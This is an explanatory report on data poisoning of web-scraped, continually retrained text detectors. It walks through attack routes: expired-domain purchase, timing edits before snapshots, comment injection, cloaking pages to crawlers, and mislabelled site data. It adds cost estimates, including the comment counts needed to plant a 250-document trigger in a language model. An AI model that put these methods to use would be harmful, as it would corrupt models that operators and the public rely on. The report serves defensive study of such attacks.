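# Data poisoning of AI classifiers that keep learning from scraped web pages

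## How a detector learns from scraped web pages

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data to change what a machine-learning model learns. The US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first attacks to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and to 2008, against spam filters. Anyone can publish a web page, so a classifier that learns from the open web has the same weakness as a spam filter, which learns from mail that anyone can send.

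The classifiers in this report are detectors, which decide whether a text belongs to a class such as spam, phishing or machine-written prose. A detector typically scores each text and flags it if the score passes a threshold. A false positive is a harmless text that the detector flags, and a false negative is a text that it should flag but doesn't. Some operators train a detector only once, while others keep training it on scraped pages, which an automated crawler has copied from the web. An outsider can try to influence what these continually trained detectors learn by publishing web pages.

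Suppose the operator of a detector of machine-written articles scrapes 10,000 new pages every night, labels them, updates the model on them and has the new version in service by morning. This example is invented to help with the arithmetic, and the ways a real system differs from it usually matter.

### Why operators keep retraining

Detectors become outdated because of drift, the ordinary change over time in the texts they receive or in what counts as the class they detect. Fernando and Komninos (2026), in *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift*, describe drift in terms of probability. A detector learns from the joint distribution P(x, y), where x is the measurable features of a text and y is its correct label. This distribution is the product of P(x), how common each kind of text is, and P(y|x), how likely a text of that kind is to belong to the class. A new spam campaign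 changes P(x). If the operator decides that a human draft polished by a chatbot now counts as machine-written, P(y|x) changes even though the texts stay the same. P(x) and P(y|x) often change together.

In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) distinguish three sources of drift for detectors of machine-written text: new language models, "humanizers" (tools that rewrite machine text to get it past detectors), and slow change in how people write.

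A new language model can abruptly reduce the share of AI-written text that a detector catches. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 language-model versions rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts and trained detectors to tell the rewrites from the originals. With the threshold set to falsely flag 1% of human abstracts, detectors trained on the version they were tested on caught a median of 99.9% of rewrites. Detectors trained only on the same vendor's earlier versions still caught more than 85% for 18 of 20 new versions, but they caught 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer, the newest of the set. Because a detector can work through several releases and then fail at the next one, a fixed schedule is a poor guide to when it needs retraining.

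Commercial operators have the same problem. Conferences and journals use a detector from the company Pangram to screen submissions. Ren and colleagues found that when GPT 5.4 came out in March 2026, the detector marked only 34% of that model's abstracts as wholly or partly machine-written. Pangram (2026) acknowledged that its detector had been passing some text from the latest models as human, and gave this as the reason for its next update. By the end of May, the detector did much better on GPT 5.4. Nightly updates are meant to shorten this gap, which lasted roughly two months.

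A stronger reason to scrape is that human writing changes. According to Ren and colleagues, the standard recipe for training data takes human text from before 2022 and asks a language model to rewrite it, which yields pairs with reliable labels and needs no fresh pages. But the human text in those pairs becomes outdated. In a simulation, a detector trained on abstracts from 2010 recognised 85.9% of human sentences from that year but only 73.4% of those from 2020, so a growing share of its errors were human sentences labelled as machine-written. Current human prose would fix this, and the web has plenty of it, but mixed with machine-generated text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable pages contained machine-generated or machine-edited text in August 2026. Ren and colleagues know of no way to get verified recent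 human text except to pay people to write it. An operator who scrapes instead gets fresh text but can't be certain who wrote it.

### From crawl to release

The pipeline has seven stages: crawl, extract, label, filter, update, test and release. The best public account of a working pipeline is *Large-Scale Automatic Classification of Phishing Pages* (Whittaker, Ryner and Nazif, 2010), which describes the classifier that Google began using in November 2008 to maintain its list of phishing sites.

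Google's crawl started from web addresses in about a thousand user reports and five million links from spam mail per day. The system discarded malformed addresses and those on a hand-made list of 2,778 safe, busy sites, then loaded the remaining pages in automated browsers. It extracted features from each page, including words in the address, the host's location, the most distinctive terms in the text and whether the page had a password field. For a detector of prose, extraction mostly means separating the article from the menus. Visokay and colleagues, who scraped pages to measure the web rather than to train on it, kept only those with at least 500 characters of main text.

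Google labeled pages on its own published blacklist as phishing and all other pages as harmless, a shortcut that carried risks. The filter removed duplicates and admitted at most 150 addresses per domain per week so no single site could dominate the training data. The update ran once a day on roughly ten million addresses from the previous three months.

Before release, the new model had to reach 90% precision (the share of flagged pages that really are phishing) and 90% recall (the share of phishing pages that it flags) in two tests. The first test used all the training data. The second used only the newest data, which was left out of training for that test. A model that passed both went live, and the live classifiers reloaded their model daily.

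Between mid-April and mid-July 2009, 446 million addresses entered this pipeline and about 9.4 million became training examples, so most of what an outsider might have sent in would never have reached the model. Even so, about 51,000 of the 103,684 phishing examples in that period came from a single campaign, which used identical pages imitating one bank across hundreds of domains. The cap per domain didn't prevent this because the campaign had so many domains. The phishers had not meant to poison the training data. Whittaker and colleagues considered deliberate pollution of the training set but judged that a similar campaign of harmless-looking pages would cost more than it was worth. That judgement was about phishers' profits in 2009, when filling hundreds of domains with plausible text took more work than it does now.

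### The gradient step

In the update stage, pages change numbers. The simplest form is online learning, in which the model changes a little with each new example or batch. The basic rule is online gradient descent:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇ℓ(θ(t), x(t), y(t))

θ(t) is the list of the model's adjustable numbers, called weights, at step t. A small linear detector has one weight per word or other feature. RoBERTa-base, the neural network that Nakajima and Mizuno trained as a detector, has 125 million. The new page's features are x(t), and y(t) is the label the pipeline gave it, which may be wrong. The loss ℓ measures how badly the current model does on that page. It is near zero if the model's prediction already matches the label, and large if the model confidently predicts a different one. The gradient ∇ℓ is the direction of change in the weights that increases the loss fastest, so the minus sign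 moves the weights the opposite way, bringing the prediction closer to the label. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) studies this rule with an added regulariser, a term that in its common form pulls the weights back towards zero.

Logistic regression illustrates the formula. Let y be 1 for machine-written and 0 for human, and let p be the probability of "machine-written" that the detector gives the page. The step then adds η(y − p) to the weight of every feature present on the page, assuming each has the value 1. If η = 0.01 and the detector gives p = 0.9 to a page labeled "human", the weight of every word on that page drops by 0.009. If p = 0.1, the drop is only 0.001. The label that contradicts the detector's prediction therefore changes each weight nine times as much as the one that agrees with it,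 whether or not the label is correct.

Neural detectors follow the same rule, but they usually average the gradient over a small batch and go through the data several times. With batches of eight, the size Nakajima and Mizuno used, one pass over the invented detector's nightly crawl takes 1,250 steps.

### Archive or sliding window

Many operators retrain at intervals on stored data, as Google did, instead of updating the model in place. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues, 2025) separates the choice of which data to use from the choice of when to retrain. Operators can use the full history, which grows with every crawl, or a sliding window, which keeps the newest data and drops the oldest. They can retrain on a fixed schedule or only when a monitoring tool detects drift. In the paper's tests on models that predict hardware and software failures,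 retraining on a sliding window used up to 25% less energy than retraining on the full history.

The way a detector is updated also affects its accuracy. Ma, Saul and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Suspicious URLs*, compared the alternatives for 100 days on a live feed of 20,000 web addresses a day, about a third of them malicious. A standard linear classifier trained on one day's data and never updated got 3.5% of its judgements wrong. Retraining it daily on the previous day's data reduced the error rate to just under 3%, and retraining it on the previous 14 to 17 days, the most that fit in the machine's memory, reduced it to 1.8%. Online logistic regression, the rule worked through above, approached 1.6%. The best method, also online, approached 1% by taking larger steps on weights it had little evidence about, such as those of newly seen words. The percentages do not transfer to detectors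 that read articles, because these were linear models that read web addresses. Learning quickly from unfamiliar features would probably help those detectors too, but it can also make them quick to learn from features an attacker has just made up.

A detector trained only on recent generators may stop recognising text from older ones that people still publish. Nakajima and Mizuno trained detectors on OpenAI's three latest versions, and these caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. A single detector trained on all 23 versions still missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, although its training data included some of that model's rewrites. Research on continual learning studies how to train one model on a sequence of datasets while keeping what it learned earlier.

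The choice determines how much weight a planted page gets in training and for how long. Suppose an attacker gets 100 pages into one night's crawl of the invented detector. The poisoning rate, the share of the training data that the attacker controls, is 1% for that night's batch. In a 90-day window of 900,000 pages, the same 100 pages make up about 0.011%, and they drop out after 90 days. In a one-year archive of some 3.65 million pages, they make up less than 0.003%, but every later training run uses them until somebody removes them. Under online learning, the detector trains on them for one night only, at the full 1%, but their effect stays in the weights until training on later pages happens to remove it, even if the planted pages themselves are deleted.

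### Poisoning and evasion

An attacker can also use evasion, which leaves the training alone and changes an input so that an already trained model misjudges it. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2018) trace the history of evasion in spam. Senders misspelled suspicious words, padded messages with innocent ones and, from 2005, put the text inside images, while the filters' designers answered each trick with a new countermeasure. Humanizers are also a form of evasion. An evader has to disguise every text they want to get past the detector, whereas poisoning changes the detector itself and can affect how it classifies texts that the poisoner has never touched.

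Retraining is a normal response to evasion, but it also makes poisoning possible. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) gives an example. A spammer plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and knows that the filter retrains on incoming mail. The spammer first sends harmless messages such as "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two messages are identical to a filter that checks only which words occur. If the filter learns that the harmless messages are legitimate, the spam can get through too. The attack fails if the filter does not retrain before the spam arrives, or if the spam contains a word like "Viagra" that the filter already associates strongly with spam.

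Barreno and colleagues classify attacks in three ways. Causative attacks act on the training data and exploratory attacks do not, which is roughly the distinction between poisoning and evasion. Integrity attacks aim to cause false negatives, while availability attacks aim to cause false positives. Attacks also range from targeted, which concern a particular input, to indiscriminate, which concern a broad class of inputs.

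These distinctions give quite different attackers for the invented detector. The owner of a content farm wants all machine-written articles to pass as human, if possible. A seller of one diet supplement needs only articles about that supplement to pass, and may prefer that the detector work well otherwise, since a detector that fails everywhere attracts attention. Someone with a grudge against a newspaper wants its articles flagged as machine-written. A person who wants the detector gone could try to make it flag human writing in general, until users stop trusting it and the operator turns it off. This last attack would quickly show up in the detector's overall accuracy, but the supplement seller's attack might barely change it.

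NIST classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the training data, the model's architecture and its settings, while in a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing and can at most send queries and read the answers. Grey-box attacks fall between the two. Analysts often assume the white-box case, or at least that the attacker knows the learning algorithm. Barreno and colleagues would rather overestimate an attacker than underestimate one. Wang and Chaudhuri add that secrecy is a bad foundation for security and that outsiders can often reconstruct a model's parameters. Biggio and Roli explain that attackers who lack this knowledge usually collect similar data, train a substitute model and prepare the attack against that.

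The assumption is less extreme than it sounds for detectors that learn from the web, because the pages are public and an attacker can run a similar crawl. The detector's design is often public too. Pangram has presented its architecture in a conference paper, and Visokay and colleagues scored their pages with an open version of Pangram's detector, which is built on a freely available language model.

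Wang and Chaudhuri's analysis assumes too much about what the attacker can see. Their attacker sees the entire stream of training examples in order, including those still to come, and may alter a fixed number of them anywhere in it. The damage under those conditions is best read as an upper limit. Someone who plants 100 pages for the hypothetical detector to scrape can copy yesterday's crawl, guess the model and test drafts on the version now in service, but cannot see the other 9,900 pages that will arrive the same night.

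## How an attacker's text reaches the training data

A planted page has no effect until a pipeline trains on it, and most pages never get that far. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, split the journey into three conditions. The attacker has to get text onto a page, the crawler and the extraction software have to keep it, and the page has to pass the filters. The chance that an attempt ends in the training data is the product of three probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps worked:

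P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured)

Attackers who publish their own site can put any text on it, but they have to wait for a crawler to find it. Attackers who comment on other people's pages can choose pages that crawlers already visit, though most pages don't accept comments. Nearly all measurements of these routes come from datasets that researchers can download and inspect, which were built for language and image models. Of these measurements, those of how much text survives filtering are the least applicable to detectors, because detectors need different filters.

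### Publishing one's own pages

Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) describes one group that made more than 200 sites with basic prompts and left those prompts exposed in the sites' code. Such networks often exist to phish visitors or collect advertising money, but a poisoner could build one the same way. Even under Google's weekly cap of 150 addresses per domain, 200 domains could supply 30,000 of the 70,000 pages the invented detector scrapes each week, though a crawler would be unlikely to find all 30,000.

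If a crawler has no cap on the number of pages it takes from each site, an attacker needs only one site to supply the poisoned text. Some site owners run tarpits, programs that waste a crawler's time by answering it with an endless maze of generated pages. For *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) crawled a tarpit called Iocaine on their own machine, along with an ordinary site with similar pages. The crawl of the ordinary site ended after 395 requests. They stopped the tarpit crawl at 1,500 requests, with 5,053 addresses still in the queue.

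Zhang and colleagues also checked whether such pages reach real archives. They collected eight addresses that Reddit users had disclosed as sources of generated text, and searched for them in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many language-model datasets draw on. The six monthly crawls from January to June 2026 contained 564 distinct documents of output from three of the eight. Generated text from the other five was missing for mundane reasons, most of which could also keep an attacker's text out of the archive. One site blocked AI crawlers, and another assembled its text in the visitor's browser, so the archive stored a page without the text. A third returned only rate-limit messages, a fourth served ordinary blog pages, and Common Crawl had no record of the fifth.

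Filters remove most of what a crawler brings back. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the filtering pipelines of three public language-model datasets and ran 1,904 raw Common Crawl responses through them. The share that survived was 15.3% for C4, 8.7% for FineWeb and 0.2% for DCLM-baseline. These rates were low partly because only 28.1% of the responses were in English. But the right format can make a page much more likely to survive, even if its text is nonsense. One of the three captured sources was a blogger's home-made tarpit, whose text came from a Markov generator, a simple program that strings words together based on which ones followed each other in a sample text. When Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the tarpit's page layout and filled it with similar nonsense, 91.9% of the pages survived FineWeb's filters. Without the full stop at the end of each paragraph, only 16.4% did. DCLM-baseline's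 pipeline rejected every one of these pages, but it rejects most text, including nearly 99% of a sample of FineWeb itself.

Only one tarpit page has been confirmed in a released training dataset. In 2025, Common Crawl captured 53 pages from the maze of another tarpit, Nepenthes. Two of the crawls together held 36 of those pages, and Zhang and colleagues found one of them when they searched the FineWeb documents from those two crawls. Their rebuilt pipeline kept 3% of archived maze pages, so about one of the 36 would be expected to remain.

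These filters select for well-formed English prose. The operator of a spam detector can't use them, because the detector needs examples of spam. An operator who wants articles of every quality would probably filter less strictly too. Once a crawler finds a page, the page may therefore be more likely to enter a detector's training data than these figures suggest.

### Buying expired domains

Until 2023, research on poisoning mostly assumed that the attacker could alter the training data, and studied the effects. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an attacker could alter the data with little skill or money.

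Split-view poisoning works on datasets that consist of a list of web addresses instead of a copy of the content. LAION-400M, for example, lists the addresses and captions of some 400 million images, and everyone who wants to train on it has to download the images again. Some of the domains expire after the list is published. An attacker who registers one can serve any image at the listed address, so the person training a model can get a different image from the one the dataset's maintainers saw. The attacker doesn't need to know when a download will take place, because they control what the domain serves for as long as they own it.

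To estimate the cost of the attack, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found no record of it, and as buyable if a registrar also had it on sale. Then they ranked the buyable domains by images per dollar. For $60, they could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) or in COYO-700M, a similar dataset. For $1,000, they could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in any one of the ten datasets, depending on the dataset. Older datasets tended to be cheaper to attack because more of their domains had expired.

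Six of the ten datasets now support checks that a downloaded file matches the original, and Carlini and colleagues supplied patches that add such checks to the most popular download tool. They wrote in 2023 that they knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. Since then, people have begun to deliberately feed bad text to crawlers, and some of it is in Common Crawl.

A detector that trains on pages the same night it scrapes them has no gap between an old list and a new download, but the gap returns if the operator relies on an old judgement about a site. Suppose the invented detector's operator listed 500 local newspapers in 2024 and labels everything from them as human. If one paper closes and its domain lapses, articles published by the domain's buyer will also be labelled human. An attacker targeting LAION can replace an image but not its caption, which hinders many attacks. The fixed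 label doesn't hinder a content farm, because it wants its machine-written articles to be labelled human.

### Editing shared sites before a snapshot

The other attack Carlini and colleagues described, frontrunning, suits sites that anyone can edit and where other people soon undo the damage. Wikipedia's editors revert vandalism within minutes on average, so a false edit made at a random moment will rarely be there when somebody copies the site. But the process that makes Wikipedia's official snapshots copies articles one at a time in a documented order, and Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could predict to the minute when it would reach a given article. An edit made just before that moment enters the snapshot and stays there even if an editor reverts the live page a few minutes later. Carlini and colleagues warned Wikipedia and suggested copying articles in a random order or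 waiting before new edits enter a snapshot.

Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open dataset for language models, according to Graf and colleagues. It would matter more to a detector whose operator took much of its human-written text from Wikipedia.

A nightly crawl can be just as predictable. If it visits the same pages at about the same hour, anyone who runs one of those sites can work out the schedule from the server's logs. Nightly crawling also gives an attacker thirty chances a month, compared with one for a monthly snapshot. But the crawler picks up the corrected page the next night, so an operator who keeps only the latest copy of each page and retrains from that stored data loses the false edit. With online learning, the false edit has already changed the model's weights by then.

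### Commenting on other people's pages

Graf and colleagues chose comment sections because they wanted a route that would work across ordinary websites. They scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming anyone, they worked on stored copies of pages rather than live sites, and replaced the existing comments with questions and answers averaging 37.5 words in total. They then ran the altered pages through Dolma 3's plain-text extraction software and filters. The table applies their rates to a million crawled pages.

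| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The injected comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| The page passes the English-language check | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The last three rates multiply to 5.5%, and all the rates in the chain multiply to about 0.13%. An attacker who wants n documents in the dataset has to try n/p pages, where p is the probability that a page is included. Other researchers have found that 250 documents can plant a hidden trigger in a language model, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages (250 / 0.0013) to get that many into the dataset.

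That number applies to an attacker who picks pages without checking for comments, and nearly 97% of those attempts fail because the page has none. On pages with comments, the chance of inclusion is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%, so about 6,300 comments would be enough. However, in a larger tally of 372,883 pages with comments, Graf and colleagues found only 84,429, or 23%, that accepted posts without an account.

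A careful attacker might need far fewer comments. The filters accept or reject whole pages, so whether a comment survives depends mostly on the page around it. About 7.2% of the extracted pages passed with their original comments, not much more than the 5.5% that passed with injected ones. Graf and colleagues also had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, rewrite comments over several rounds with feedback from the filters, but survival didn't rise significantly. Choosing a better page would probably help more than rewriting the comment. Dolma 3's filters are public, so anyone can find out which pages already pass and post only there. Nobody has tested this, but the figures suggest that a few hundred comments could then yield 250 documents.

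Other things would make the attack harder than the estimate implies. Many sites run spam protection that doesn't appear in a stored copy of the page, as Graf and colleagues acknowledge. They showed that automated posting works, but only on their own installations of WordPress, the most common platform, with anonymous comments allowed. A crawler also has to revisit the page after the comment appears. The filtering rates come from a single pipeline.

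If the invented detector's 10,000 nightly pages resembled Common Crawl, about 340 would have comments, and an attacker who posted on all of them would get text through extraction on about 245. Dolma 3's filters would reduce that to 13. A detector's own filters might remove fewer, or the operator might discard every comment during extraction, which would block this route. Comments that remain can affect the detector more than their length suggests. The logistic-regression detector in the earlier example adjusts the weight of every word on a page by the same amount, so the weights of words in a short comment change as much as those of words in the article above it.

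Some language-model developers have another model rewrite scraped pages in cleaner prose. In Graf and colleagues' test, rewriting removed almost all poison made of random characters but kept about two-thirds of plain false claims. Operators of machine-text detectors can't use this step, because a detector would learn nothing useful from pages that a machine had just rewritten.

Adverts failed as an alternative because of how browsers display them, although anyone can buy space on thousands of sites through an advertising exchange without asking each publisher. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in stored pages and found that 92.9% were empty placeholders, which a script fills only when someone opens the page. Common Crawl doesn't run scripts, so it doesn't capture those adverts. They then loaded 10,000 pages in an automated browser that does run scripts. Most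 slots filled, but 75.9% held a frame from another site, whose contents browsers keep separate from the text of the surrounding page. Another 5.6% had text in the page itself, but all of it was either Google's automatic topic links or stray program code, not advertisers' text. Sponsored articles avoid this problem because the publisher puts their text on the page. Graf and colleagues left them out because a publisher approves each one, which makes them hard to place in large numbers. A poisoner with money who needs only a few pages might still use them.

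### Showing crawlers a different page

A server can send one page to a crawler and a different page to a human visitor. Requests normally include a User-Agent header, which identifies the visiting software, and the server can choose its reply based on that header or the network address the request comes from. Spammers have long used this trick, called cloaking, on search engines. An attacker can use it to send poisoned text to a crawler while a reviewer who opens the page in a normal browser sees nothing wrong.

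Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, used the trick to find out which scrapers supply which chatbots. They set up 20 websites, each with ten details that changed with the visitor. One scraper might read that Alice comes from New York, while another read Los Angeles. They then asked 18 chatbots about the sites and worked out from the answers which scraper had supplied each one. Chatbots often repeated details that the sites had served only to search engines' crawlers. Many of the scrapers posed as ordinary browsers, and some switched between several identities. The chatbots looked these pages up to answer a question, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone trained on them. But a server can vary its pages in the same way for a scraper that collects training data, and it could easily single out a detector's crawler that announces its name.

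Most sites that treat AI crawlers differently do so to keep them out. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) compared how news sites responded to requests under the names of two Anthropic crawlers. Among reputable news sites, 16.9% actively blocked both, compared with 9.8% of misinformation sites. Such blocking can help a poisoner, even though it isn't itself poisoning, because a crawler that loses more of the reputable pages collects a worse mixture.

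Other sites serve decoy pages to waste the time of unwanted crawlers. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for websites, offers a feature called AI Labyrinth that sends these crawlers convincing machine-generated pages, and a site owner can turn it on with one switch. A pipeline that ignored a site's request to stay away could end up training on the decoys, and might label them as the site's own writing.

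New conventions for AI readers give attackers more openings. Cloudflare can convert pages to Markdown, a plain-text format, for AI agents. The consultant David McSweeney warned, according to Search Engine Land, that this feature passes the agent's request for Markdown on to the original site, which reveals that the visitor is a machine. He demonstrated that the site could then return different content. Site owners can also publish a file called llms.txt, written mainly for language models. Common Crawl requested these files from a large random sample of sites in July 2026 and received 598,298 text responses, so material that people have little reason to read is already entering a public archive.

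No one knows how many pages show false text to AI crawlers and normal text to people. Comparing the two views is not a reliable way to find out, because they often differ for innocent reasons. For *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, Zhang (2026) fetched thousands of pages in October 2026 with both a simple crawler and an automated browser. Among pages where the browser could read the main content and the crawler's request appeared to succeed, the crawler failed to get that content 11.4% of the time. It mostly received empty page frames, bot checks or incomplete text, so an operator who flagged every mismatch would mainly be flagging broken pages.

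### Poison Fountain

In January 2026, a project called Poison Fountain began asking site owners to feed bad data to AI crawlers. Landymore (2026) reported in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that the project's website describes machine intelligence as a threat to the human species and says the project wants to damage it. An insider told The Register, a technology news site, that the project's members work for major American AI companies.

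Participating site owners set up their servers to forward crawlers' requests to a central feed, which returns newly generated text or code each time. The developer can therefore change the poison on all of these sites at once, and announced 11 new versions between February and June. Zhang and colleagues, who studied the project, also found that the developer had written more than half of the posts in its Reddit forum. This suggests that the service depends heavily on one person, and it leaves the size of its following uncertain.

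Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from the feed in August 2026. Three annotators checked 322 of them by hand and found at least one defect in 68%, such as faulty logic, misuse of a real programming tool or an invented fact. One sports report mentioned a nonexistent baseball team, the Fort Worth Astros. The filters behind StarCoder2, a public code-training pipeline, accepted 93.6% of the code, compared with 95.0% of raw code from GitHub. The text passed less often. C4's filters kept 50.8% of it, FineWeb's 13.0% and DCLM-baseline's 0.1%. None of the pipelines rejected text because of its errors. Most of the rejected text failed a rule that most words must contain a letter, which also removes a lot of genuine technical documentation.

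Poison Fountain's known reach is tiny. Common Crawl stored 14 documents from the feed in the first half of 2026, ten of code and four of text, all from the developer's own address. Zhang and colleagues found one independent site running Poison Fountain, and Common Crawl had no record of that site. AI companies don't publish what their own crawlers collect, so they may hold much more. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a model on the output, and it is unknown whether Poison Fountain has changed any trained model. The finding that 250 documents can teach a model to respond to a trigger doesn't settle the question, because those documents all trained the model to give the same response to the same trigger, while Poison Fountain's errors are scattered across many subjects.

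### r/poisonAI and the rabies story

Members of a better-publicized Reddit forum post invented news for AI systems to pick up, and the forum gained about 46,000 followers between its start in January and August 2026, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). AdNews calls the forum r/poison, but Reddit's statement in the same article calls it r/poisonai. Reddit has taken no action against it because it considers the forum clearly satire.

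In June 2026, members spread a story that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies. Search Assist, an AI feature of the search engine DuckDuckGo, then gave Trump's death as fact. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) records that the answer cited a false article on a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report. DuckDuckGo said someone had "deliberately tricked" the feature, and corrected the result.

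The evidence suggests that DuckDuckGo's search assistant read a false page, although many accounts describe the incident as data poisoning. The answer named its source and appeared within weeks of the invented deaths, and DuckDuckGo could fix it without retraining a model. *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, refers to "poisoned training or input data", which leaves both explanations open. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* relays a hoax that raises the same confusion. A journalist published a made-up ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, and chatbots were repeating it in less than 24 hours. Developers don't retrain large chatbots that fast, so the chatbots had almost certainly looked the page up.

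A detector that updates every night could learn from a page within a day, so speed alone wouldn't distinguish the two. But a false story doesn't necessarily poison a detector. If a person wrote the rabies story and the pipeline labels it as human writing, a detector of machine-written text has learned from a correct label. Output from Poison Fountain's generator would mislead the same detector only if the pipeline labeled it as human.

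## How scraped pages get their labels

A scraped article arrives without a label, and usually nothing on the page proves whether a person or a machine wrote it. Operators therefore infer the label from the site the page came from, its date, users' reports, hired annotators' judgments, another model's output, or the detector's own output. Outsiders can influence most of these, sometimes without meaning to.

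### Trusting the site

Labelling by site takes little work, because one decision covers everything the site publishes from then on. But the label's accuracy depends on everyone who can publish there, including the owner, staff, guest writers and any later buyer of the domain.

Suppose the invented detector labels every article from established news sites as human-written. The operator has a chatbot write the machine-written examples, including 60 weather reports a night. The detector soon gives such reports a probability close to 1 of being machine-written. Then one of the news sites starts using the same chatbot to write its weather reports, and 40 of them enter training each night labeled "human".

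If the detector can't tell the two groups apart, it gives all 100 reports the same probability p. Under the logistic-regression rule, each of the operator's 60 reports raises the weights of its words in proportion to 1 − p, and each of the site's 40 lowers them in proportion to p. Ignoring other pages that use the same words, the weights settle where

60(1 − p) = 40p

so p falls to 0.6. The decision boundary, which separates the texts that the detector flags from those it passes, has moved into machine-written territory, and the region that counts as human has grown. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector would still flag these reports. With a threshold of 0.9, which a cautious operator might choose to protect human writers, it would miss them all, and seven mislabelled reports a night would have been enough. A content farm that uses the same chatbot for its own weather reports benefits too,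 although neither the farm nor the newspaper has attacked anything.

A detector that can tell the groups apart may have learned quirks of the site instead of the difference between human and machine prose. *GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026), which describes the commercial detector of that name, gives an example from a set of scientific papers. The human text was all in lower case with stray spaces around the punctuation, while the machine text had normal capitals and spacing. A detector could do well on that data by checking for capitals, and anyone who noticed could evade it by typing in lower case.

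Real newspapers have already made the change in the example. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran Pangram's detector on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. It marked 5.2% as machine-written and another 4% as a mixture. The combined share was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. For weather reports from papers owned by Advance Publications, it was 81%. An operator would have trouble noticing the change from the sites themselves, since only seven of 200 flagged articles checked by hand disclosed any use of AI.

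If 3,000 of the invented detector's nightly pages came from small papers like these, about 280 would get a wrong or partly wrong label, nearly three times the 100 pages the attacker planted in the earlier example.

### How much new text is machine-written

AI-generated text is more common on the rest of the web than in newspapers. The marketing agency Graphite found that the share of online news articles, blog posts and listicles that are mainly AI-generated had stayed near 50% for more than a year, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). FlowingData's *Estimating how much text on the internet is generated* (2026) quotes a study that found roughly 35% of newly published websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025.

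Newer pages are much more likely to show signs of AI authorship. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found significant signs of it in 10% of a random sample of English-language pages from July 2026, but in more than a third of the pages published after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A crawler that looks for new articles every night collects these newer pages.

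Bestvater and colleagues' 10% is well below the 24% that Visokay and colleagues estimated for August 2026, although both studies used Common Crawl and an open version of Pangram's detector. Part of the gap probably exists because Bestvater and colleagues reported the share of pages that the detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues added a second detector for English pages and corrected for the errors of both.

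Choosing sites carefully reduces contamination but doesn't remove it. Visokay and colleagues estimated that 11.6% of pages on the web's most central domains, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, contained AI-generated or AI-edited text, compared with 27.5% on the least central. In Bestvater and colleagues' samples from 2026, the share was around 1% on .edu and .gov sites. But if all of a detector's human-written examples came from universities and government offices, they would poorly represent how other people write.

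### Text from before 2022

Developers usually train on human text from before 2022, which largely avoids the problem. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, started from about 28 million human-written documents, all from 2021 or earlier and more than half of them reviews. Pangram describes this cut-off as a precaution against "data poisoning", by which it seems to mean accidental contamination. Turnitin, whose detector many universities use, is less specific in *AI Writing Detection Capabilities*, which mentions "authentic academic writing" from "a period of time".

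Researchers use slightly different cutoff dates when they label text as human-written. *Learning to Rewrite* (2024) excludes human text from after 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT came out. *DeBERTa-Sentinel* (2026) uses a collection of web pages compiled in 2019. *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) uses paragraphs from scientific papers published before 2022, a date it describes as "guaranteeing" human authorship. "Guaranteeing" is a little too strong, because programs that generate text are older than ChatGPT, but such collections probably contain little machine-generated text.

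The publication date in a page's code is easy to fake, because the site's owner writes it and can put any year there. The Pew Research Center found such a date in only 10% to 15% of pages. A copy archived before 2022 is much better evidence of a page's age, because nobody can now add pages to a crawl from that time. This makes old archived text the hardest of the substitutes to poison. But the text becomes outdated, and Pangram acknowledges that the company will have to adjust its training data as language changes.

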